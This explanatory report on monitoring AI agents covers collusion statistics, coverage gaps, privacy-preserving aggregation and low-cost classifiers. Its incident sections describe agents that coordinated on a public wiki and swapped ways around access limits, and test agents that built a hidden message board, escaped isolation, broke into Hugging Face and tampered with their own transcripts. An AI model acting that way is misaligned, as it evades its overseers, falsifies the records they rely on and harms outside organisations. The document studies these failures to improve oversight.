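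Collusion can be hard to distinguish from ordinary cooperation. As an example of unprompted collusion, *Colosseum* prints a private message in which one agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the other take a cheaper one, so that they avoid duplicating work. In most offices this would count as good teamwork. It could become a problem if the pair kept the best tasks for themselves, but the message alone does not show that they did.

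Intent is no easier to use as a test. In the United States, companies that keep prices high simply by watching each other generally do not break the law unless there is evidence of an agreement. An AI agent may have learned to do this without any instruction, and Idowu and colleagues doubt that investigators could trace the behaviour to a particular agent or training decision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, therefore uses "colluding" only for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent.

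Who can decide which cooperation is allowed depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The retailer can write down which of its agents may divide work or approve each other's requests. A marketplace can put similar terms in its contracts. On the open internet, there may be no agreed rule to compare the statistics with, and often no record of how honest agents behave. Idowu and colleagues point out that for new uses of AI, it may not yet be established what normal competition looks like.

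When a statistic raises suspicion, an operator can learn more by intervening than by collecting more correlations. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying the agents' interactions under changed conditions, for example with some of their communication removed. If the retailer closes the channel between two agents and their overlap disappears, the channel was probably responsible. If the overlap continues, a shared model or schedule becomes the more likely explanation, although the agents could also be following an arrangement they made before the channel closed.

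## What did the records show when AI agents really coordinated?

Researchers have used simulations to test most methods of detecting coordination, so they already knew which agents were working together. Two incidents in mid-2026 left records of agents that coordinated without anyone planning it. In one, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a public wiki as a message board. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a message board on one of the company's servers and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

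### A dormant wiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison dates the agents' first posts, which were lists of links, to 24 May 2026. On 2 June a volunteer moderator noticed them and began to clean up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

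The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, described the episode in a report on 4 September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. The agents shared answers to timed research questions and advice on getting around limits on their internet access.

A simple count of edits would have revealed that something was wrong. Twenty edits in a decade is one every six months, so 13,000 in a week is more than 300,000 times the normal rate. The source of the edits was also unusual. About 98.5 percent of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. But ordinary spam could produce both figures, and Azure has many other customers, so no one could tell from either figure whether the agents were cooperating or whose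 they were.

One person monitored the wiki and spent weeks deleting pages by hand. According to the technology site tbreak, activity dropped after visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses viewed the wiki on 21 June. That suggests somebody at OpenAI had found the posts. The public learned about them from outside researchers almost eleven weeks later.

### A test that was certain to find coordination

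The Collective's report relies on quotations from the posts. In a single-author preprint, *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) used the same public dataset to look for statistical evidence of the coordination. The data include 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages) by 3,103 named agents, and 5,217 deletions. The revision and agent counts are lower than the Collective's 18,000 posts and 3,700 names, and Murtuza does not explain the difference.

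The first test counted how often two different agents revised the same page within a short time of each other. It then shuffled the agents' names 2,000 times to see what counts chance would produce. The p-value was 0.0005, which looks like strong evidence of coordination.

The test would have given a significant result on almost any data, because the code had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both revisions. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore involved two different agents, so the actual data scored 100 percent and no shuffle could score higher.

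For example, suppose agent A saves a page twice and agent B then saves it once. These three revisions form three pairs, one that joins A to A and two that join A to B. If the analyst discards the A–A pair, both remaining pairs join different agents, so the score is two out of two. Some shuffles put A's name at both ends of a remaining pair and lower the score to one, but none can raise it above two. The real data therefore always score at least as high as the shuffled data, even if A and B act independently.

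The error did not show in the p-value either, because 0.0005 is the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza caught it only because the number of pairs equaled the number of pairs with different agents.

### What the corrected test could and couldn't find

For the corrected test, Murtuza formed the pairs without using the agents' names. The main version covered 606 agents with at least five revisions each and left out eight very busy pages. Of its 27,162 pairs, 24,052 joined different agents, or 88.55 percent. This was significantly *lower* than in the shuffled data (p = 0.001). The result was the same in direction with other minimum numbers of revisions:

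| Minimum revisions per agent | Pairs | Pairs joining different agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

The agents' revisions therefore clustered with the same agent's earlier ones, not with other agents' revisions. Murtuza attributes this mainly to individual agents that built up long lists of links over several saves.

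The test had almost no chance of finding coordination between agents. If the 606 agents had made equal numbers of revisions, assigning names at random would have produced different agents in about 99.85 percent of pairs, or roughly 27,120 of the 27,162. Even if no agent had saved the same page twice in a day, the number of pairs with different agents would have been only about 40 higher. Murtuza acknowledges that a test with so many agents of similar size has limited power.

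Shuffling names across the whole wiki also broke up the pairs that an agent creates with itself through ordinary repeated saving. An agent that saves a page five times in an hour creates ten such pairs. An analyst could merge each agent's consecutive saves into one before testing, so that repeated saving would not hide a weaker link between agents. Murtuza instead suggests a more elaborate permutation test that preserves the dependencies between pairs.

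No version of this test can detect an exchange in which the recipient only reads, because the dataset records saves, deletions, reversions and probes but not page views. If one agent posts an answer and another reads it and leaves, they have cooperated without creating a pair of revisions. To link the two agents, an investigator would need a log of page views or the second agent's trace.

### From 33 messages to 4,320

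Murtuza got a much clearer answer from the text of the posts, but only after reading some of it. The first search used seven general words for communication, such as "message", "reply" and "notify", and matched 33 revisions. The count stayed at 33 after a correction added 3,175 more revisions, including those to the wiki's front page, where the Collective had found much of the conversation it quoted.

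Murtuza then sampled the posts and found that the agents used other words. "Relay" appeared in 2,868 revisions, references to numbered question rounds in 3,058, and lines signed with an agent's name in 3,592. A new search built from this vocabulary matched 4,320 of 13,692 revisions, or 31.6 percent. If those 4,320 are the true total, the first search found less than 1 percent of them.

The new figure is still an estimate. Murtuza checked 132 of the matched revisions, and every one contained at least one of the more reliable terms, such as "relay" or "confirmed". That is good evidence against stray matches on web addresses, but an agent might write "confirmed" in a note to itself rather than in a message to another agent. The check also doesn't measure how many messages the new search missed.

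The order of revisions is a weak sign of communication between agents. Murtuza labeled a revision "coordination" if a different agent had made the previous revision to the same page within 24 hours. This was true of 62 percent of revisions, which is unsurprising on a site where thousands of agents were posting. The new search of the text found communication in 37 percent of the revisions with this label and about 22 percent of those without it. The label is therefore related to communication, but a monitor that relied on it would be wrong about most of the revisions it flagged.

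A monitoring agent that searched for keywords would have had the same trouble with vocabulary, because an operator who wrote the list in advance would probably have chosen words like the original seven. A language model that read a sample of posts would have had a better chance of spotting the coordination. The agents wrote in plain language, and it is easy to recognise without a list when they ask for the status of a round or sign off to a colleague.

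### Zeros that were errors

Several of the paper's first results were zero, almost always because of mistakes in the analysis. Such mistakes matter beyond this dataset because a zero in a compliance report looks like good news.

One mistake was to label each revision only by the first rule it matched. The broad "coordination" rule came early and matched most revisions, so four rarer categories, including attempts to restore deleted material, had a count of zero. Murtuza replaced the single label with a yes-or-no answer for each category, so that one revision could count as both communication and an attempt to restore a page.

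A second group of mistakes broke the links between records. One file listed a page as "--help" and another listed it as "dse/--help", so the program matched none of the 5,217 deletions to a page's history. After a correction, it matched 3,969. The program had also removed agents with only one or two revisions before looking for restored pages, even though the search was meant to find agents that appear once to restore a page. A standard date-reading function also silently dropped valid dates in a slightly different format.

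After all these corrections, the program still counted zero restored pages because it was looking for events of the type "recreate", which the dataset does not contain. The dataset instead links restored pages to the deletions they followed, through a field that Murtuza had overlooked. This field links 62 revisions by 53 named agents to deletions by the moderator. No correction could change one other count of zero, because the records of agents probing the site list neither a page nor an agent and so cannot be connected to anyone.

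The wiki's front page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of revisions. Adding the eight busiest pages to the main test raised the total from 27,162 pairs to 556,513, so the result would have depended mostly on those pages. Murtuza at first removed them from every analysis, which also removed some of the most important conversation. The final version leaves them out only where their pairs would dominate the result.

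One of the paper's positive findings is weaker than it looks. Pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Murtuza takes this to mean that deletion discouraged the agents. But nearly all activity on the wiki ended on 22 June, so a page that the moderator deleted on 20 June would have had fewer revisions the following week even if deletion had no effect. The p-value is tiny because there were many deletions, and it cannot rule out this explanation.

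The paper also covers only one site. Fortune (2026) reported on other sites that agents had used, and one of the Collective's researchers said the new evidence pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more. The wiki's statistics can't show how much of the agents' communication took place elsewhere.

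### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The second incident involved different agents, according to the researchers Fortune interviewed. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead they left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

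OpenAI had several earlier warnings. The table combines those in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August with Hugging Face's own discovery.

| Date | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the July outage do not learn how significant the board is |
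| 27 June | A security tool reports a scan of OpenAI's internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the package server | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server, rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face finds an intruder and cuts off its access | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July |
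| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual requests involving identities and permissions inside OpenAI | OpenAI stops the test and links it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI was the first to notice the agents' unauthorised communication, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face noticed the attack itself before OpenAI did. None of OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack while it was happening. The blogger Philipp Dubach points out that Hugging Face cut off the agents six days before OpenAI's alert. That alert came from activity inside OpenAI's own network that OpenAI says played no part in the attack.

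The alert of 5 July is an example of an operational metric that led to the discovery of a compliance breach. The agents had sent so much traffic to the package server that it failed. Responders trying to restore the service found an unauthorised user account and settings that had been changed. They fixed the weakness they had found, but within three days agents built a new message board on the rebuilt server.

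The decision of 27 June was a failure of response rather than detection, because the tool had worked and responders had correctly identified both the test and the message board. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Neither company could identify the attackers from its own records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not which model was behind it. OpenAI was aware that its agents had misbehaved internally but didn't know they had reached Hugging Face. The companies connected the two incidents by matching their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored with a third company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had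 also found the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence.

### The records that nobody was watching

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a single message between them was enough to establish a breach. The message board eventually held tens of thousands. Detecting this coordination therefore did not require any of the statistics that compare agents with a null model.

At the time of that breach, the package server stored the messages, and OpenAI kept transcripts of what each agent did, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. During the test, however, OpenAI mainly watched its network and the use of accounts and permissions. Many agents also shared one login on the package server, so the agent that had written a file could not be identified from the account name alone.

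OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests in this incident. The company claims its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

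That claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which tested its current monitors rather than those it had in July. By then it had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. It has not published a false-positive rate. If a monitor also raised alarms on thousands of harmless runs, the decision might have been the same as on 27 June, that the test need not stop.

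A reviewer who read a single transcript from an agent on the message board could have learned that other agents existed, that they were exchanging information and that some of them were attacking another company. Chetan Arora gave a common but different description of the incident when he told The Indian Express that "individually, none looked suspicious" and that the danger appeared only at the level of the group. This may be true of the network traffic, where one agent's requests could resemble ordinary downloads, but it isn't true of the reasoning in the transcripts.

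### How investigators reconstructed events

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intrusion from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. According to an extract from the company's technical timeline, its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions cover four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. Commercial models had refused to help because their safeguards blocked the attack code in the evidence, according to the security company Elastic. A monitoring agent built on another company's model could fail in the same way when an operator needs it.

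OpenAI also gave access to three outsiders, who spent six days at the company. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

Of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the test, roughly 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, around 60 percent of the material on the board was about the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them, and that stealing the answers was secondary. Nobody could have learned this from statistics on the timing or number of messages.

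No system had recorded which agents directed which others, but investigators could also reconstruct this lineage afterwards from the text of the messages. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

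Three people could not read all the material, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data during a later visit. METR warns that its datasets still omit a small part of the activity, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

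Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate. Agents had researched ways to alter their own records because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read them. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. The Indian Express reports that roughly one agent in five tried to tamper with its records, a figure that includes failed attempts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. To check an affected transcript, an investigator would need to compare it with a record from another machine, such as the package server.

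OpenAI's own review compared millions of past runs. Two of its findings bear directly on what a monitor should count:

- During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have shown no change.
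- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

An operator could have used both facts in the second finding, task difficulty and the amount of reasoning, to decide which transcripts to read first. OpenAI recognised the importance of these facts only after the attack.

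### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model uses tools and is at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack. For models in its later Astra class, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI is also standardising how it monitors networks and permissions across its research systems, adding sensors to individual machines, and building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once.

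The rules for responding have changed too. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. A pause after one hour could have prevented most of that spread.

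Under this rule, a severe alert now stops the work unless someone finds a reason to continue. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule would have helped then only if OpenAI had classed a network scan by its own test agents as severe. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one that staff cannot clear in time interrupts a training run or a test. OpenAI plans eventually to have the most severe alerts shut down the activity automatically, which would make the false-positive rate even more important.

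### The search through old logs

In September OpenAI disclosed further incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. It is now searching its stored records for others. According to The Indian Express, the review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI uses AI to sift the data and plans to devote more computing power to the task.

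METR's smaller investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study some 1,300 transcripts and the message board. That is around $300 per transcript, including METR's experiments. At that rate, 10,000 transcripts would cost about $3 million. Most monitoring costs far less, because a first pass only has to identify which transcripts deserve a closer look.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have carried out unauthorised activity involving them. Stored logs made those warnings possible, but some organisations received them long after the agents had left.

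## What does a monitor fail to cover?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI already had software that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run that software on the tests involved. This was a gap in coverage. Coverage is a share, and its value depends heavily on which denominator the operator chooses.

Suppose the retailer's AI agents run 1,000 sessions in a week. In 950 of them, an agent answers a customer, making 6 tool calls on average, and the monitor receives the records. In the other 50, an agent checks stock against suppliers' invoices, making 76 tool calls on average. These 50 sessions run on an outside platform that sends the retailer no logs. The figures below are invented, and all describe the same week.

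| What the retailer counts | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Tool calls | 9,500 | 5,700 | 60% |
| Kinds of output (text, voice, images, code) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Organisations that handle an order | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The retailer could truthfully report 95 percent coverage even though the monitor receives only 60 percent of tool calls, because the longest tasks run on the unlogged platform.

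The most useful denominator is usually the unit in which a breach occurs. Sessions are a reasonable choice for a rule about replies to customers. For a rule about what agents may read or pay for, the retailer should count tool calls. If one tool call in 500 breaks such a rule, there are 19 breaches in the week, and the monitor never receives the records of seven or eight of them.

Coverage falls faster when a rule requires comparisons between organisations. If six of ten road contractors share their bids with a monitor, it can compare only 15 of the 45 possible pairs.

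### Estimating the denominator

An operator can't tell from its records alone how many are missing, but another source sometimes supplies the total. For example, if a model's provider bills a retailer for 20 million tokens and the monitoring agents' logs account for 12 million, the logs cover 60 percent of the billed tokens. The invoice doesn't include systems that somebody else pays for.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can also estimate how many AI systems have been missed. Suppose the IT department's register lists 40 AI systems, a scan of network traffic finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The scan found 24 of the 40 registered systems, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all systems, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different systems, so about four are on neither.

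This estimate assumes that the register and the scan miss systems independently. But employees often run unregistered systems on their own devices, where a scan of the company network can't find them either. The true total is therefore probably above 50.

### Unregistered and unmonitored systems

Rao and colleagues report that employees with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some queries. One workshop attendee described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where".

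Companies also leave some known agents unmonitored. New Relic surveyed 2,575 people, including 278 IT and engineering professionals in financial services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Monitoring Gap*, 22 percent of financial firms run AI agents with no monitoring and 38 percent monitor their agents. If the remaining 40 percent have no agents, then 63 percent of firms with agents (38 of every 60) monitor them. That figure could overstate how many agents are monitored, because a firm that monitors one agent out of 50 might still have answered yes. However, New Relic sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a gap.

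### Outputs and actions outside the log

A monitor that checks text cannot judge a photo that an agent sends to a customer. It can check a voice call only through a transcript, which may contain mistakes. An operator overstates its coverage if it counts such sessions as covered because their text reached the monitor.

The gap is larger when an agent runs code. An agent's own log typically contains its reasoning, its actions and the results from its tools. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that this log does not show what a program did once the agent ran it. If the stock agent writes a script and runs it, the log may contain a single tool call even though the script opened 300 files. AgentSpy instead records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. It reports a violation if even one system call reads a private key.

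Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning their models return, so the customer's log contains the model's actions but not its readable reasoning. Only the provider can then monitor the reasoning.

### Logs split between companies

The records of one task often belong to several companies. For the $84 kettle refund, they might be divided like this:

| Company | Records it probably has | Records it probably lacks |
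|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | How customers use the model, if another company hosts it |
| Model host | Requests to the model and its answers | Whether a person approved the refund |
| Retailer (the deployer) | Orders, approvals, company policy | The model's internal workings |
| Payment company (a tool provider) | The payment | The conversation that led to it |

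Developers, hosts and providers have only partial information for monitoring, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on what its customers report. Deployers, in turn, lack information about third-party applications. Attendees told NIST they had no way to know what those applications would do with their data.

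*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. Even if the bank were willing to pay for complete logs, the data would be spread among companies that do not share it.

Common standards only partly solve this problem. Duraphe argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the Model Context Protocol improves control over agents' access but has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. OpenTelemetry's draft conventions supply some of the missing fields. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), open software for running agents increasingly offers tracing that links every model call and tool call in a run. But a common format doesn't oblige the payment company to send its records to the retailer.

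### Agents without lasting identifiers

A monitor also needs to know which records came from the same agent. Software for building agents often doesn't provide this, according to Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), a French summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers from universities, civil society and industry examined the four most widely used agent frameworks and found no persistent identifiers and no record of who had approved which tasks.

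The evidence for this potentially important finding is thin. AI agents wrote the summary, Le Fil IA published it without a human reading it, and it names neither the study nor the four frameworks. It also doesn't show how many operators have added the missing records themselves. Still, the finding about approvals is plausible, since OpenTelemetry's published fields don't include a person's approval either. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a dashboard that records prompts and tool names may be inadequate for an audit if it doesn't record approvals or who made each request, or if it lacks protection against tampering.

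Without lasting identifiers, any statistic that depends on an agent's history becomes unreliable. GAAT can quarantine an agent after six violations. But if an agent commits one violation a day and receives a new identifier every day, after six days GAAT's records will show six agents with one violation each, and GAAT may only raise an alert for each violation instead of quarantining the agent. Counts of agents also become unreliable. Agents on the German wiki chose their own names, so the thousands of names there may not match the number of agents.

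Engineers are still working on how to identify AI agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identification was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. Research cited by Rao and colleagues explains that an identifier that reveals nothing by itself can still expose the agent's user if somebody combines it with the times and details of the agent's activities.

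### Privacy and contract terms

Companies cannot lawfully share some records with the monitor. Rao and colleagues cite research on two such barriers. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a company may have promised its business customers not to share their information.

Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, which an operator would have to remove before sharing a log. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for monitoring teams of coding agents, reports 1,326 records containing secrets in its authors' own data.

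### Clio and aggregation

Another solution is to share statistics about conversations without sharing the conversations. The best-known system of this kind is Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as the topic and the user's request. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
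2. A second model converts each short summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the similar ones into clusters.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and a language model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
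5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, which analysts can browse.

At the retailer, a system like this might report that 18 percent of conversations were about goods that arrived broken, and that the share had doubled since last month, without anyone having to read individual conversations. The method also finds categories that no one defined in advance, which a keyword search like the first one on the German wiki cannot do.

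Aggregation removes much of the evidence needed to check compliance. A cluster of conversations about broken goods would not show whether a person approved an $84 refund, because that approval is recorded in a single trace. Clusters also hide rare events. If a retailer discards clusters with fewer than 50 customers, a fault that led to wrongful refunds for 12 customers will not appear as its own cluster. Coordination between two agents is rarer still, and once their conversations are in separate clusters, an analyst cannot link them.

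Tamkin and colleagues call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity, as Rao and colleagues note. They also warn that patterns from Clio may not apply to AI systems with different uses and users.

Clio's privacy depends on minimum cluster sizes and on language models following their instructions, and neither gives a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy gives one by adding random noise to each published count, so that including or removing one person barely changes the result. Noise of around ten conversations would make no practical difference to a cluster of 5,000, but would make a count of 12 almost meaningless.

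Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Rao and colleagues also mention research by Chatterji and colleagues that publishes aggregated findings about ChatGPT users. Rao and colleagues contrast both with monitoring tools that stay entirely inside one developer or deployer and rely on other privacy safeguards. A company could combine the two approaches by sharing aggregates with outsiders and giving its own investigators restricted access to the traces.

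### Storage, computation and review

Even where a company can lawfully collect everything, it may decide not to pay to do so. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes too expensive to be practical. They give no figure for storage, which can be the cheapest part of logging for a small operator.

Suppose each of the retailer's 10,000 monthly refund traces contains 3,000 tokens, or about 12 kilobytes of text. A month of traces is then 120 megabytes, which costs less than a cent a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Having a language model read every trace and write a 50-token verdict on each costs about $65 at the token prices used earlier for the kettle. If the model flags 288 tasks, as in the earlier comparison of rules and language models, and a person earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each, the review costs $1,440.

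Storage costs matter more at a larger scale. Storing the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost about $1 million a month at the same price.

At least one kind of monitor now needs much less computation to run in real time. Anthropic uses classifiers to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised chip for language models, summarises the results for an older and a newer version.

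| | Original version (2025) | Newer version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Separate classifiers check every input and output | A cheap check covers everything; a costlier one examines what it flags |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on harmless use | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of harmless queries refused |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the 23.7 percent from a random sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges by counting the tokens that each classifier would have to read and write. The 1 percent figure is also an estimate, but for traffic to a different model, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, differences in measurement alone are unlikely to explain a fall this large.

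Most of the saving in compute comes from a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model produces anyway as it processes text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probe's score determines which exchanges go to a second stage, which averages that score with the score of a small separate classifier. If the probe used no extra compute and the second stage added 23.7 percent to the compute for each exchange it examined, total compute would rise by 1 percent when about one exchange in 24 reached the second stage.

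Google has tested a similar cascade for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe passes about 8 percent of traffic to a language model, and the combination performs better than the language model alone at about 2 percent of the cost. These figures are hard to reconcile, because sending 8 percent of traffic to the language model should cost at least 8 percent as much as sending all of it, unless those exchanges are much shorter than average or the figures come from different versions.

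An operator of AI agents can't assume that its own monitoring will add only 1 percent overhead. Anthropic's classifiers look for jailbreaks in conversations, while a compliance monitor may have to follow hundreds of tool calls. *Exstill* reports that moving from short inputs to long ones was the hardest part of Google's work. A probe also needs the model's activations, which a retailer usually doesn't receive when it rents a model from another company.

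A cascade also has two coverage figures. The probe examines all traffic, but the more capable classifier examines only what the probe flags. A company that reports "100 percent monitored" should state which figure it means.

Human review is harder to make cheaper. For a banking customer-service agent studied by McKinsey, human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of variable running costs and tokens 20 to 25 percent, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. These figures cover only one type of agent, and its oversight may include approving actions as well as checking alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen add that a reviewer who judges whether a bank's agent has discriminated against a client needs to understand banking as well as how to sort alerts.

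One recommendation is that companies monitor high-risk agents closely and others lightly. An agent that checks loan applications deserves more attention than one that summarises meetings. This makes better use of a limited budget than monitoring every agent equally, but it depends on knowing in advance where the risk is. A company should therefore keep at least basic records of its low-risk agents, since storing text costs little.

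### What developers disclose

OpenAI has made the broadest commitment, which is to monitor all tool use by its Astra models. According to *Exstill*, this now includes all tool-using requests from outside customers, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. The commitment doesn't cover conversations in which an Astra model only writes text. Some tool use may also go unmonitored in practice, despite the commitment. To find out how much OpenAI actually monitors, someone would have to compare the monitor's records with an independent count, such as the billing records for tool use.

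Developers disclose less about older and internal uses. OpenAI, for example, gave no percentages for its monitors' coverage at the time of the Hugging Face incident. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found no developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about offline monitoring, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions after they happen.

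GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that companies report, for each type of deployment, the fraction of model outputs they monitor.

| Deployment | Sessions | Monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents | 900,000 | 99% |
| Training runs | 90,000 | 80% |
| Security tests | 10,000 | 0% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 96% |

A company that published only the last row would conceal that it monitored none of its security tests, which may be its riskiest work. GovAI's measure would reveal this. The measure would be even more useful if companies reported both sessions and tool calls for each row, because a fraction of "outputs" could mean either. GovAI's other recommendations concern how well monitors work on the activity they cover.

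### Who should hold the statistics

Developers have the best technical access, because only a company that runs the model can use a probe or read reasoning that customers receive in encrypted form. But a developer doesn't know whether a retailer's manager approved a refund, and it has a commercial reason not to publish embarrassing figures about its own model.

Deployers know their own rules, approvals and customers, so they can better judge most breaches of company policy. But they are judging themselves, and a retailer may be reluctant to look for wrongful refusals that save it money. It also can't compare its agents with another company's.

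An outside auditor has less reason to hide a bad result, but it depends on the records the company provides, as METR did at OpenAI. An auditor working continuously with a company could check the denominators, for example by comparing invoices with logs, but it would need a contract giving it access to raw traces.

Regulators can compel companies to hand over records and can compare many companies at once, so they are the natural choice to hold the data for checking rules about collusion. They have little need for every raw conversation, and a central store of conversations would be a serious privacy risk and an attractive target for thieves. Rao and colleagues also cite research that found no central body for reporting flaws in AI systems, so it is often unclear which regulator would receive the data.

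The most workable arrangement divides the data by purpose. The company that produced the raw traces keeps them for a fixed period. It gives its auditor the numerator and denominator for each type of deployment, and the auditor checks them against traces it chooses itself. Regulators receive the totals and can demand particular traces when the totals or a complaint justify it. For rules about several companies, someone outside those companies must hold the linked records, as the city does with the road contractors' bids.

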